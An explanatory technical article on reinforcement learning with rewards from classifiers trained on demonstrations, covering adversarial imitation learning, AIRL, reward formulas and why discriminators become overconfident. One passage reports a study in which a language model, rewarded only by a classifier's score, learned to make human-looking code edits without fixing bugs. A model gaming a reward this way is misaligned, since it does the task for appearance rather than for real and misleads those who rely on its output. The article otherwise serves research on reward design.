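# Rewards from classifiers trained on demonstrations, and how classifier errors build up during training

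## How a classifier can stand in for a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (such as a robot, a game player or a language model) by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Usually an engineer writes a formula or program to compute the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one.

Imitation learning starts from examples instead. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy, a rule for acting, by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, collectively "the expert". One branch of the field still uses reinforcement learning, but with a surrogate reward in place of the task reward that nobody wrote down. It trains a classifier, a model that sorts examples into two classes, to tell recorded expert behaviour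 from the agent's own, and then rewards the agent for behaviour that the classifier scores as expert-like. Papers on the method usually call the classifier a discriminator.

### An arm, a block and a return

When a robot arm has to lift a block off a table, its controller receives a description of the situation, called the state, at every time step and sends out an action. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real arm on tasks like this in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. The states were camera images of 84 by 84 pixels, and the actions were desired movements of the arm's hand. The policy, which picks the action in each state, is typically a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions. Training changes the network's weights. A demonstration is a recorded run of the task, such as the images and movements from a session in which a person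 steers the arm by remote control.

Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 at the step when the block is lifted and 0 at every other step. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, in which a reward $t$ steps into the run is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a lift at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61 and a lift at step 100 gives about 0.37, so maximising the return favours the quicker lift. It also gives value to steps that have no reward of their own, such as opening the gripper above the block, because the later lift depends on them.

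The same discounting yields a compact description of everything a policy does. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

which says how often the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits counting for less. Multiply each entry by the reward for that state and action, add everything up, and the result is the policy's expected return. Something useful follows. Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected return under every reward that depends on states and actions, including a reward that nobody knows. An agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore does as well as the expert by the expert's own unstated standard.

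### Why the reward is hard to write

The reward for the block could simply be its height, but the arm can't measure that, so someone must add a sensor or write a vision program. Each new task needs its own equipment. Singh and colleagues report that earlier projects used thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open.

Then someone must decide what counts as lifting. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) counts picking up a spatula as a full success only if the spatula leaves the table completely, the grasp is on the handle and the hold stays stable afterwards. *SOLE-R1* (2026), another robot-learning paper, counts a run as a success if the success condition holds at any time step, so a brief lift is enough. Both rules are reasonable, but an arm that pinches the block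 by one corner and drops it a second later would succeed only under the second.

Simple substitutes can fail. For a task where the arm had to drape a cloth over a box, Singh and colleagues tried a hand-written reward based on the distance between the robot's hand and a goal position. The hand went straight to the goal without draping the cloth. Some qualities are hard to express as a formula at all, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), who train legged robots in *PDM*, give the naturalness of a motion as an example.

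A person who cannot write a formula for the reward can often still do the task, and a recording of them doing it will include the firm grip and the steady hold without anybody having listed them. But guiding a robot by hand or by remote control is slow and awkward, which is why Singh and colleagues asked users only for pictures of finished outcomes, 80 per task. A recording also doesn't show which of its features mattered, so the classifier has to pick them out and may pick the wrong ones.

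### The training loop

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the procedure in detail. The demonstrations come first, and they stay fixed. The policy and the classifier both start from random weights, and training then cycles through these steps:

1. The agent acts. The current policy drives the arm through several attempts, and the system records every state and action.
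2. The classifier learns from both sources. Pairs of state and action from the demonstrations get the label 1, and pairs from the agent's attempts get the label 0. The classifier outputs a score $D(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, which one reads as the probability that the pair is the expert's. Its loss is $-\ln D$ on an expert pair and $-\ln(1-D)$ on an agent pair, so training pushes expert scores up and agent scores down.
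3. The score becomes a reward, $r(s,a) = -\ln(1 - D(s,a))$, which grows as the score approaches 1.
4. The policy learns. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher return under this reward.
5. The agent acts again with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

Santana illustrates one cycle with numbers. The expert's run scores 0.9 and the agent's scores 0.3. After the policy update, a new agent run scores 0.7. The classifier then trains on the new behaviour and lowers that run's score to 0.5. The reward formula converts the agent's three scores into rewards of 0.36, 1.20 and 0.69. The last two rewards are for identical behaviour. A hand-written reward never changes like this, and many of the method's potential problems stem from this change.

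The classifier is retrained because a frozen one is easy to exploit. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, and it soon finds states unlike anything in the classifier's training data that the classifier mistakenly scores highly. Singh and colleagues tested this on three real tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping the cloth and shelving a book. Policies trained against a fixed classifier succeeded in 0% of trials on every task. Adding the agent's own states to the classifier's training data as negative examples gave success rates of 0%, 100% and 60%. When a person also labeled between 25 and 75 images during training, all three rates were 100%. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but a difference between 0% and 100% is unlikely to be due to chance. Retraining prevents this exploitation, but it also labels the agent's successful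 attempts as negatives, along with its failures.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The loop goes back to *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). Ho and Ermon started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward under which the expert scores higher than any other policy, then trains an agent on that reward. Many such algorithms take a lot of computation because they run a full round of reinforcement learning every time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that if nothing restricts the choice of reward, the two stages together return a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure, so one can train a policy to match that measure directly instead.

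Exact matching is useless in practice, though. A handful of demonstrations covers a tiny fraction of the possible states, so the recorded frequency of nearly everything is zero, and an exact match would forbid the arm from ever going anywhere the expert happened not to go. Ho and Ermon needed a softer measure of mismatch. They found it in generative adversarial networks, a technique from image generation in which one network produces samples and a second learns to separate them from real ones. With the expert labelled 1, the objective is

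$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an expected discounted sum over runs of the policy named beneath it. The 2016 paper reverses the labels, so $D$ is high for the agent, but most current software uses the convention above. The first two terms measure how well the classifier separates the expert from the agent. The inner maximisation finds the best classifier for the current policy, and the outer minimisation adjusts the policy so that even the best classifier struggles to separate it from the expert. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, favours policies with some randomness in their actions. Ho and Ermon set this weight to zero on every task but one.

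For the best possible classifier, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is zero only when the two measures coincide, so perfect imitation is the optimum. The guarantee holds only for the best classifier, which the algorithm never computes. It alternates between one gradient step on the classifier and one small step on the policy, so the agent always learns from the current classifier.

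The method still worked well when Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using small sets of expert runs that each contained about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder physics tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of expert performance, and on a simulated humanoid it matched the expert with every dataset size they tried.

The obvious alternative is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each demonstrated state, with no trial and error and no reward. The policy therefore trains only on states the expert visited. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of where any demonstrator held it, the policy has no data for that position, so it errs a little more and drifts further. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* that recent, more expressive networks fit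 the demonstrations better but still have this problem, because they get no correction in the states that the policy itself reaches. A classifier can score those states, and the return takes account of where each action leads. On the simulated humanoid, cloning never got past 60% of expert performance. But cloning needs no practice runs, whereas Ho and Ermon's method needed about as many as it took to train the expert from the true reward. On Reacher, a simple reaching task, cloning also made better use of the demonstrations.

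Another alternative is a reward model fitted to human comparisons. People choose the better of two outputs, and the model learns to give higher scores to the kind of output they choose. Each label is therefore a judgement of quality. Labels in adversarial imitation record only who produced the behaviour, so they require no human judgement but carry less information. Singh and colleagues object that comparisons are hard to make early in training, when every attempt is equally bad.

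Both robotics and language modelling use the adversarial method. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy this way and ran it on a real robot, which climbed obstacles and did a flip on command. *Booster Lab* (2026) applies classifier-based motion rewards to humanoid walking. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reward language models for answers that a classifier cannot easily tell apart from reference answers.

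### Expert, successful or optimal

Researchers also train classifiers on distinctions other than expert versus agent. The reward formulas look much the same for each distinction, but the labels differ.

Some classifiers separate success from failure, using labels that do not depend on who moved the arm. *PAKT* (2026) trains one classifier on wrist-camera images for each assembly task, such as inserting a peg, and gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. *WoVR+* (2026) labels every frame from the first success onward as positive, and labels the frames before it and all frames of failed runs as negative.

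Other methods try to identify the good behaviour in a mixed set of demonstrations. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes several demonstrators of unknown skill. Demonstrator $i$ has an expertise level $\alpha_i$, the probability that a state-action pair in that person's data came from the optimal policy and not from a suboptimal one. The classifier estimates the same probability for each individual pair. Without optimality labels to train on, the method trains a model to predict which demonstrator a pair came from, then uses those predictions to separate the pairs into two groups, optimal and suboptimal. An expert then labels five pairs to settle which group is which.

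Now suppose the agent succeeds, but with one flaw. The arm first swings wide of the block, then comes back, grips it properly, lifts it and holds it steady.

| Part of the agent's run | Expert (1) or agent (0) | Success (1) or failure (0) | Optimal (1) or suboptimal (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm swings wide | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The arm returns and grips the block | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The block is up and stays up | 0 | 1 | 1 |

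The middle column follows the rule in *WoVR+*, and the last assumes that an optimal policy would grip and hold in the same way. The column of zeros is a problem because it gives low target scores to a successful run, which *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) identifies as a cause of worse learning. Asking about optimality avoids this problem only until the agent starts practising, when Pan and colleagues also push down the scores of everything it does. They acknowledge that increasingly competent behaviour still counts as suboptimal in the classifier's training.

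Mixing up the questions can greatly reduce performance. Pan and colleagues ran the 2016 algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot with a set of demonstrations, about half of them optimal. The average reward was 1,387 when the algorithm treated every demonstration as expert and 5,660 when it was given only the optimal ones.

An output can also look like an expert's without being successful. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a language model to fix bugs in code, using a classifier that distinguished human fixes from the model's. With the classifier's score as the only reward, the model learned to make small, human-looking edits but got no better at fixing bugs. When they multiplied the score by a pass-or-fail result from unit tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. Bou and colleagues found that a classifier's score alone did as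 well as a reward for exact correctness when the task was multiplying four-digit numbers. It probably matters that a product is just a number, which gives a classifier hardly anything to judge except whether it is right, while a bug fix can look exactly like a programmer's work and still fail its tests.

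## What the score means, and how it should change as the agent improves

For any given agent, a short formula gives the best possible classifier's score. The formula shows what the score measures and why scores should move towards one half as the agent behaves more like the expert.

### The best possible score

Take one state-action pair, such as closing the gripper when it is just above the block. Let $\rho_E$ be the share of the expert's discounted steps that fall on this pair, and $\rho_\pi$ the agent's share. These are the two occupancy measures, rescaled to add up to one. If the training data holds equal numbers of expert and agent examples, the quantity that the classifier maximises at this pair is proportional to

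$$\rho_E \ln D + \rho_\pi \ln(1-D).$$

Its derivative with respect to $D$ is $\rho_E/D - \rho_\pi/(1-D)$, which is zero at

$$D^* = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi}.$$

A flexible enough classifier can reach this value at every pair separately. Dividing $D^*$ by $1-D^*$ leaves $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$, the density ratio, which is how much more often the expert visits the pair than the agent does. Taking logarithms gives

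$$\ln\frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \ln\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score. Most classifier networks compute the log-odds first and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1, so estimating the density ratio takes no extra computation.

A score therefore compares how often the expert and the agent do the same thing. If this grip makes up 2% of the expert's steps and 1% of the agent's, its ideal score is 0.67. When the agent's share rises to 2%, the score falls to 0.5, and at 4% it falls to 0.33, even though the grip is equally good in all three cases.

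The score also depends on the ratio of agent to expert examples in the training data. With ten agent examples for every expert example, the ideal log-odds are $\ln 10$ lower everywhere than with balanced data, so a pair that the agent and expert produce equally often scores about 0.09 instead of 0.5. The order of the scores stays the same.

The ratio also depends only on the classifier's inputs. Wiliński and colleagues reduce each language-model answer to eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. Two answers with the same eight numbers get the same score, even if their wording is very different.

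### An agent that succeeds more and more often

Suppose the expert lifts the block in every run, the agent lifts it in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the classifier receives only the outcome, success or failure. Successes make up all of the expert's data and a fraction $p$ of the agent's, so

$$D^*(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+p}, \qquad D^*(\text{failure}) = \frac{0}{0+(1-p)} = 0.$$

The usual reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, is 0 for a failure. The table gives the reward for a success and the best accuracy any classifier could achieve on equal numbers of expert and agent runs.

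| Agent's success rate $p$ | Ideal score of a success | Reward for a success | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.62 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% |

At a success rate of 0.9, nine in ten of the agent's runs are successes labelled 0. A success still scores above one half, because the expert's runs supply even more successes labelled 1. The ideal classifier's score for success falls as the agent improves, but it always stays above the score for failure. The reward for success shrinks to about a seventh of its starting value and stops there. Labelling the agent's successes as negatives therefore does not reverse the reward by itself, and the agent would learn the wrong behaviour only if the real classifier differed from the ideal one.

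In the last row of the table, the score of 0 for failure is only the limit as $p$ approaches 1. When $p=1$, neither the agent nor the expert fails, so the current data contains no failures and the formula for failure's score becomes zero divided by zero. In practice, the score then depends on older data or on what the network retains from earlier training.

The ranking also depends on the expert never failing. If the expert succeeds in 80% of runs and the agent in 95%, a success scores 0.46 and a failure scores 0.80, so the agent earns a reward of 1.61 for failing and 0.61 for succeeding. Even a perfect classifier would push this agent back towards the expert's failure rate, because the method rewards matching the expert rather than outperforming it.

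An ideal classifier's accuracy on new data falls to 50% by the end of training, and its average loss per example rises to $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Zhang and colleagues trained two policies side by side in simulation. One followed a recorded human motion frame by frame, and its runs served as the expert demonstrations. The other learned to match the first through the classifier. When both policies had the same amount of randomness in their actions, the classifier's loss settled near the ideal 0.69. A classifier with only a few fixed demonstrations can memorise them, and its scores then stay far from one half.

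### From score to reward

The formula $-\ln(1-D)$ is one of several ways to turn a score into a reward. Each can be written in terms of the log-odds, $\ell$, and for an ideal classifier each depends only on the density ratio. The table shows each formula's reward at five density ratios. The last row uses a formula that a computer search found in 2025.

| Reward | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
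| Softplus, $-\ln(1-D)=\ln(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| Log-odds, $\ell$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\ln D$ | −2.40 | −1.10 | −0.69 | −0.41 | −0.10 |
| Forward KL, $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0 | −1.39 | −23.03 |
| Search result | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

The log-odds reward is the sum of the softplus and $\ln D$ rewards. Near a ratio of 1, it is twice as sensitive to changes in the ratio as either of them. The softplus reward flattens out where the agent goes too often and keeps growing where the agent goes too rarely. The $\ln D$ reward is close to zero where the agent goes too rarely and falls without limit where it goes too often. A method's name does not reliably identify its reward in the literature. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) uses $\ln D$ as the reward of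 Ho and Ermon's 2016 method, while most later papers use the softplus.

Each reward corresponds to a different measure of mismatch. The softplus goes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Averaging the log-odds over the agent's own behaviour gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions. It differs depending on whose behaviour one averages over. Averaging over the agent's gives the reverse KL, and averaging over the expert's gives the forward KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues designed the reward $-\ell e^{\ell}$ so that its average over the agent's behaviour equals minus the forward KL.

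This forward-KL reward is the only one in the table that doesn't rise with the ratio. It peaks at a ratio of about 0.37, where the agent visits a pair nearly three times as often as the expert, and turns sharply negative where the expert visits more often than the agent. In the block example with $p=0.5$, a success earns −1.39 and a failure earns 0. The average reward, $\ln p$, rises with $p$, but a policy update holds the rewards fixed and so pushes the agent towards failing. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) has a different derivation in its appendix that gives the ratio itself as the reward for forward KL, which rewards success more than failure.

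The forward-KL reward can work on continuous tasks, which are less stark than a choice between two outcomes. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that it did about as well as the log-odds on four simulated robots, with three training runs per setting. They suggest that the policy first spreads out around the expert's behaviour and then closes in. But in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks, varying dozens of settings at random, and the forward-KL reward did so badly that they dropped it after the first round. They suspect the exponential term, which can produce enormous values, and capping the reward did help. Both results could be right if the reward works only after careful tuning.

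Among the other three, Orsini and colleagues found no overall winner. The log-odds did best with demonstrations from a trained program, the softplus did best with human demonstrations, and $\ln D$ was slightly behind. Some of the differences came from the sign of the reward, which affects how long the agent keeps an episode going. Zhang and colleagues compared the softplus with a straight line cut off at zero to prevent negative rewards, and saw only small differences.

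### A search for a better mapping

Chirra and colleagues used a language model to search for a better formula. They started from the four hand-designed rewards in the table, written as short programs. In each of ten rounds, they drew 20 pairs of programs from the current pool and gave each pair, with its results, to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote a new program combining the two. To test a program, they trained agents with it on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between the agents' behaviour and the expert's. This distance is roughly how far the points of one data set must move to turn it into the other. The ten best programs went on to the next round. The search over all 200 candidates took about three hours.

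The winner was

$$r(\ell) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,D\,\big(\tanh \ell + 1\big),$$

and they named the resulting method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning, or DAIL. On the game used for the search, it brought the agent 20% closer to the expert than the softplus did, and raised the return by 12.5%.

The more informative tests used tasks that played no part in the search, namely two other simplified Atari games (Asterix and Breakout) and five simulated robots. On the games, DAIL beat all four hand-designed rewards by a wide margin on every summary measure. On the robots, it had the highest mean return, but its median was slightly below that of the log-odds, which did best on the reaching task. DAIL also still outperformed the softplus when Chirra and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

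The advantage depended on how they trained the classifier, though. They tried four forms of regularisation, meaning restrictions that keep the classifier from fitting its data too closely, and also trained it with no restriction. DAIL won in three of these five settings. The largest gap came with spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the network's output can change. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert, DAIL scored 0.80 there and the softplus scored 0.32. With no restriction, the softplus was ahead, 0.85 to 0.80.

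Chirra and colleagues begin their explanation of DAIL's stability with the log ratios of the pairs the agent visited. Most were between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching down to about −2, which they associate with nearly random behaviour. At −2, the softplus reward is 0.13, or 18% of its value for matched behaviour, while DAIL's reward is 0.002, less than 1% of its value for a match. DAIL therefore gives almost no reward for nearly random behaviour, but its reward still rises noticeably as behaviour close to the expert's improves.

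DAIL's reward also always lies between 0 and 1. The DAIL paper suggests this may help, as capping rewards has elsewhere in reinforcement learning. But it can't be the whole reason DAIL works well, because the formula's two factors stay within the same limits and each did worse alone than their product. The factor with the flatter curve did worst.

The policy's randomness on a simulated running robot provides further but weaker evidence. With the formula found by search, randomness fell to nearly the level of an agent trained on the true reward, whereas the softplus left the policy more random. This is weaker support because a policy can settle firmly on bad actions. The repeat searches are more persuasive. A second run on the same game produced formulas of much the same shape, and a run on Breakout found the same formula, up to a factor of two, among its best five.

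DAIL's formula does not come from a valid divergence, so no theory guarantees that training converges on the expert's behaviour. The formula also stays the same throughout training, although the spread of ratios changes as the agent improves.

### When every score is one half

If the agent matches the expert exactly, $\rho_E = \rho_\pi$ and the ideal score is 0.5 at every pair that they visit. Every reward in the table is then constant, at 0.69 for the softplus, 0 for the log-odds and 0.25 for DAIL. This does no harm to an agent that has finished learning. But a new agent trained from scratch with the saved classifier would get the same reward at each step for gripping the block as for knocking it off the table, if the expert sometimes did both. The data do not determine the score for anything that neither the expert nor the old agent ever did. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust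 Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that such a classifier is unsuitable as a reward.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that the score at this point is a poor measure of how well the policies perform the task. They gradually replaced the first policy's reward for following the recorded motion with a reward for matching the second policy. The classifier's reward stayed at about 0.69 for every mix, even when the first policy was rewarded only for matching and both policies failed the task. The two policies resembled each other, and the classifier had no information about whether either could run.

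Earlier in training the score is informative, but the reward for the same behaviour keeps changing. According to *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), a good learned reward should vary smoothly between similar states and stay the same throughout training.

### Recovering a reward that another agent can use

Fu and colleagues keep the adversarial training but build the classifier differently. The agent's own probability of choosing each action, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is known, so they put it directly into the formula for the score:

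$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Only $f$ has to be learned. When the agent matches the expert, the score is one half everywhere as before, but that now requires $e^{f}$ to equal $\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the expert's probability of the action. If the expert grips the block 90% of the time in some state and pushes it 10% of the time, both actions score 0.5, while $f$ is −0.11 for gripping and −2.30 for pushing. The expert's preference can therefore still be read from $f$, though not from the score. The method, called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains the agent on the log-odds, which equal $f - \ln\pi(a\mid s)$.

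Fu and colleagues assume an expert whose probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with how good the action is. Under that assumption, $f$ equals the advantage, which measures how good an action is relative to the alternatives in the same state. An agent can learn from the advantage, but the advantage depends on the environment the expert acted in. In one of their tests, an agent had to go around the left side of a wall to reach a goal. A reward based on the advantage is higher for going left, even if the opening moves to the right and going left leads into the wall.

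The underlying problem is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward with

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over an endless run the added terms cancel in sequence and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on anything the agent does. The best policy is therefore the same for every $\Phi$, and demonstrations from an optimal expert cannot show which version the expert had in mind. Researchers call this change reward shaping.

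AIRL's answer is to split $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The term $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping, and $g$, which depends only on the state, is the reward to keep. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state has only one possible result, and chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step.

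In small artificial problems with 16 states, $g$ recovered the true reward. In the maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently found the new route. The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot whose front two legs the researchers shrank and disabled after learning the reward. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward learned a new gait, crawling on the two hind legs, and scored 130, about 40% of the 316 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. A policy that the 2016 method had trained on the healthy robot scored −59, but this comparison somewhat favours AIRL because the older method's policy never practised with the damaged body.

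Later researchers got mixed results when transferring learned rewards. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) list several studies that found poor transfer and attributed it to the linking condition or gaps in the proof. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead attribute it to unstable reinforcement learning, and report much better transfer after using one algorithm to learn the reward and another to train the new agent. Their theoretical argument assumes mostly random transitions between states, which is a poor description of a robot arm that can only move to nearby positions.

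*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that observing one expert determines an unrestricted reward only up to shaping. Determining it more precisely requires either restricting the reward, for instance to depend only on the state, or observing two experts in sufficiently different environments. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses this ambiguity. Within one environment, any shaped version of the true reward compares policies correctly, and the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is one such version. The method therefore clones the expert first, then uses the clone's log-probabilities as the starting reward for adversarial training.

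AIRL is still in use. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (Ishihara, 2026) adapts it to control a simulated vehicle's speed. But making the reward reusable can worsen imitation in the original setting. Fu and colleagues found that AIRL matched the 2016 method when its reward could depend on actions as well as states, while the state-only version halved the score of a simulated running robot, from 1,840 to 892. Orsini and colleagues found that feeding the agent's action probabilities into the classifier, which lets AIRL keep a usable reward at equilibrium, made imitation significantly worse.

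## Why the classifier becomes overconfident near expert behaviour

Once the agent behaves like the expert, the classifier should be uncertain which of them produced a given behaviour. In practice it rarely is, because it trains on a fixed, fairly small set of demonstrations, and a large network can nearly always find something that separates those recordings from everything the agent does.

### Confidence, accuracy and overconfidence

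A score's confidence is its distance from one half. A score is overconfident when it is further from one half than $D^*$, the score that follows from the true density ratio. Confidence is not a problem when the score matches $D^*$. For example, if the expert always lifts the block and the arm lifts it in only 1% of its runs, $D^*$ for a success is about 0.99, so a classifier that gives a success 0.99 is confident and correct.

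Accuracy depends only on whether each score is above or below 0.5. Suppose the arm now succeeds in 90% of its runs, so the correct score for a success is 0.53. One classifier gives every success 0.53, another gives every success 0.95, and both give every failure 0. On new runs, both have an accuracy of 55%, because they are right about all of the expert's runs and the tenth of the agent's runs that fail. But the first has an average loss of 0.66 and the second 1.37. A classifier that gave every run 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, which is better than the second. A loss well above 0.69 on data from outside the training set is therefore a sign of overconfidence that accuracy does not reveal.

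Low confidence doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table game with pegs, a ball and goals, the classifier's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%. Both are close to the values expected when the agent matches the expert perfectly, yet the agent played badly. The classifier had learned something sensible, since its score fell steadily when the researchers took expert data and increased only the distance between peg and ball. But the expert's actions stayed within about ±0.2 metres per second while the agent's ranged over ±1.0, so the classifier may have separated the two by the size of the actions alone.

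Differences like that are real but may have nothing to do with doing the task well. If the expert's gripper is dark and the agent's is light, an ideal classifier working from camera images scores every expert image 1 and every agent image 0. These scores correctly identify who produced each image, so they are not overconfident by the definition above, but they are useless as a reward because the agent gets the same low score whatever it does. The warranted score would return to one half only if the density ratio were computed without the gripper's colour. Near expert behaviour, a classifier can therefore go wrong by memorising its particular demonstrations or by using a real but irrelevant difference, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

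### Why the gap grows as the agent improves

An untrained robot arm differs from the expert in so many ways that the classifier can tell them apart without using irrelevant details. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes how, as the agent improves, the features that matter for the task become less useful for telling it from the expert, so the classifier has to rely more on irrelevant ones.

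In the block example, this pressure grows as the agent improves. For a classifier that uses only the outcome of each run, the lowest possible average loss is 0.03 when the agent succeeds 1% of the time, 0.48 at 50%, 0.66 at 90% and 0.69 at 100%. Memorising the demonstrations can bring the training loss close to zero in every case, so it lowers the loss very little at the start of training and much more at the end.

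The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is the score minus the label. If the grip and the lift have already brought a demonstration's score to 0.99, the derivative has a magnitude of only 0.01, so the demonstration has little effect on each training step. If they leave the score at 0.5, the derivative is fifty times as large, and it affects the weight given to every feature that correlates with the labels in this sample, including features that would not correlate with them in a larger sample.

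The demonstrations are also easy to memorise because they never change. The agent's runs are new in every cycle, so memorising them does not help for long. But a classifier that memorises the objects' starting positions in 100 demonstrations can tell the expert's data from the agent's throughout training by checking whether a run starts from one of those layouts. Later data do not correct this mistake, because each new agent run starts from a layout that isn't in the demonstrations and is labelled 0, as the classifier already predicts.

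An image generator controls every pixel, so it can in principle remove any detail that distinguishes its images from real ones. Żołna and colleagues point out that a robot does not control where the objects start or how bright the room is. If the classifier's score depends on these things, the robot cannot raise it by changing its behaviour.

Classifiers can also be overconfident early in training. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe classifiers that give poor behaviour scores near 1 at this stage, which causes sudden spikes in the reward. These spikes can fade as the classifier trains on more data, because the expert and the agent still differ in ways that matter, but few such differences remain near expert behaviour.

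### Memorised block positions

Żołna and colleagues tested the explanation on simulated robot arms. A person steered the arm through 100 demonstrations of each task, and the classifier received observations such as camera images but not the expert's actions. In the basic task, the arm had to lift a red block. A harder version added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task. Behavioural cloning did about as well with the extra blocks as without them, but ordinary adversarial imitation did much worse. Its classifier reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations.

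The researchers then recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of the classifier's training data. These held-out demonstrations are a good stand-in for the perfect agent that training is supposed to produce, because that agent's runs would come from the same distribution as the expert's. A classifier that has trained on neither should give both the same scores on average. In the test, scores on the training demonstrations approached 1, while the held-out demonstrations scored below 0.5. With the softplus reward, a score of 0.99 gives a reward of 4.61 per step, and a score below 0.5 gives less than 0.69. A perfect agent would therefore have received a small fraction of the reward given to the training demonstrations, and its scores would have fallen further once the classifier trained on its runs as negatives.

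Testing the classifier on held-out demonstrations can show whether it has memorised its training data, but not whether it relies on a consistent difference between expert and agent, such as the gripper's colour, because the held-out demonstrations also show the expert's gripper. A person would have to demonstrate the task on the agent's own arm to test for that.

A control experiment supports this explanation. Every training episode started from a block layout copied from one of the demonstrations, so the classifier could no longer use the layout to tell the expert from the agent. The agent did much better, even though the evaluation still used new random layouts. The extra blocks had evidently hurt performance through their effect on the classifier, not by making the task harder.

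In another experiment, an oracle replaced the classifier and always rewarded expert images with 1 and agent images with 0, like a classifier that perfectly tells them apart by an irrelevant difference. On the basic lifting task, the agent still reached about half the reward of the best method. It could learn only because its algorithm also replayed the demonstrations and their rewards of 1, which presumably drew it towards similar states. With the extra blocks, its average reward was below 5 out of 200. So success on an easy task is weak evidence that a classifier's scores are informative.

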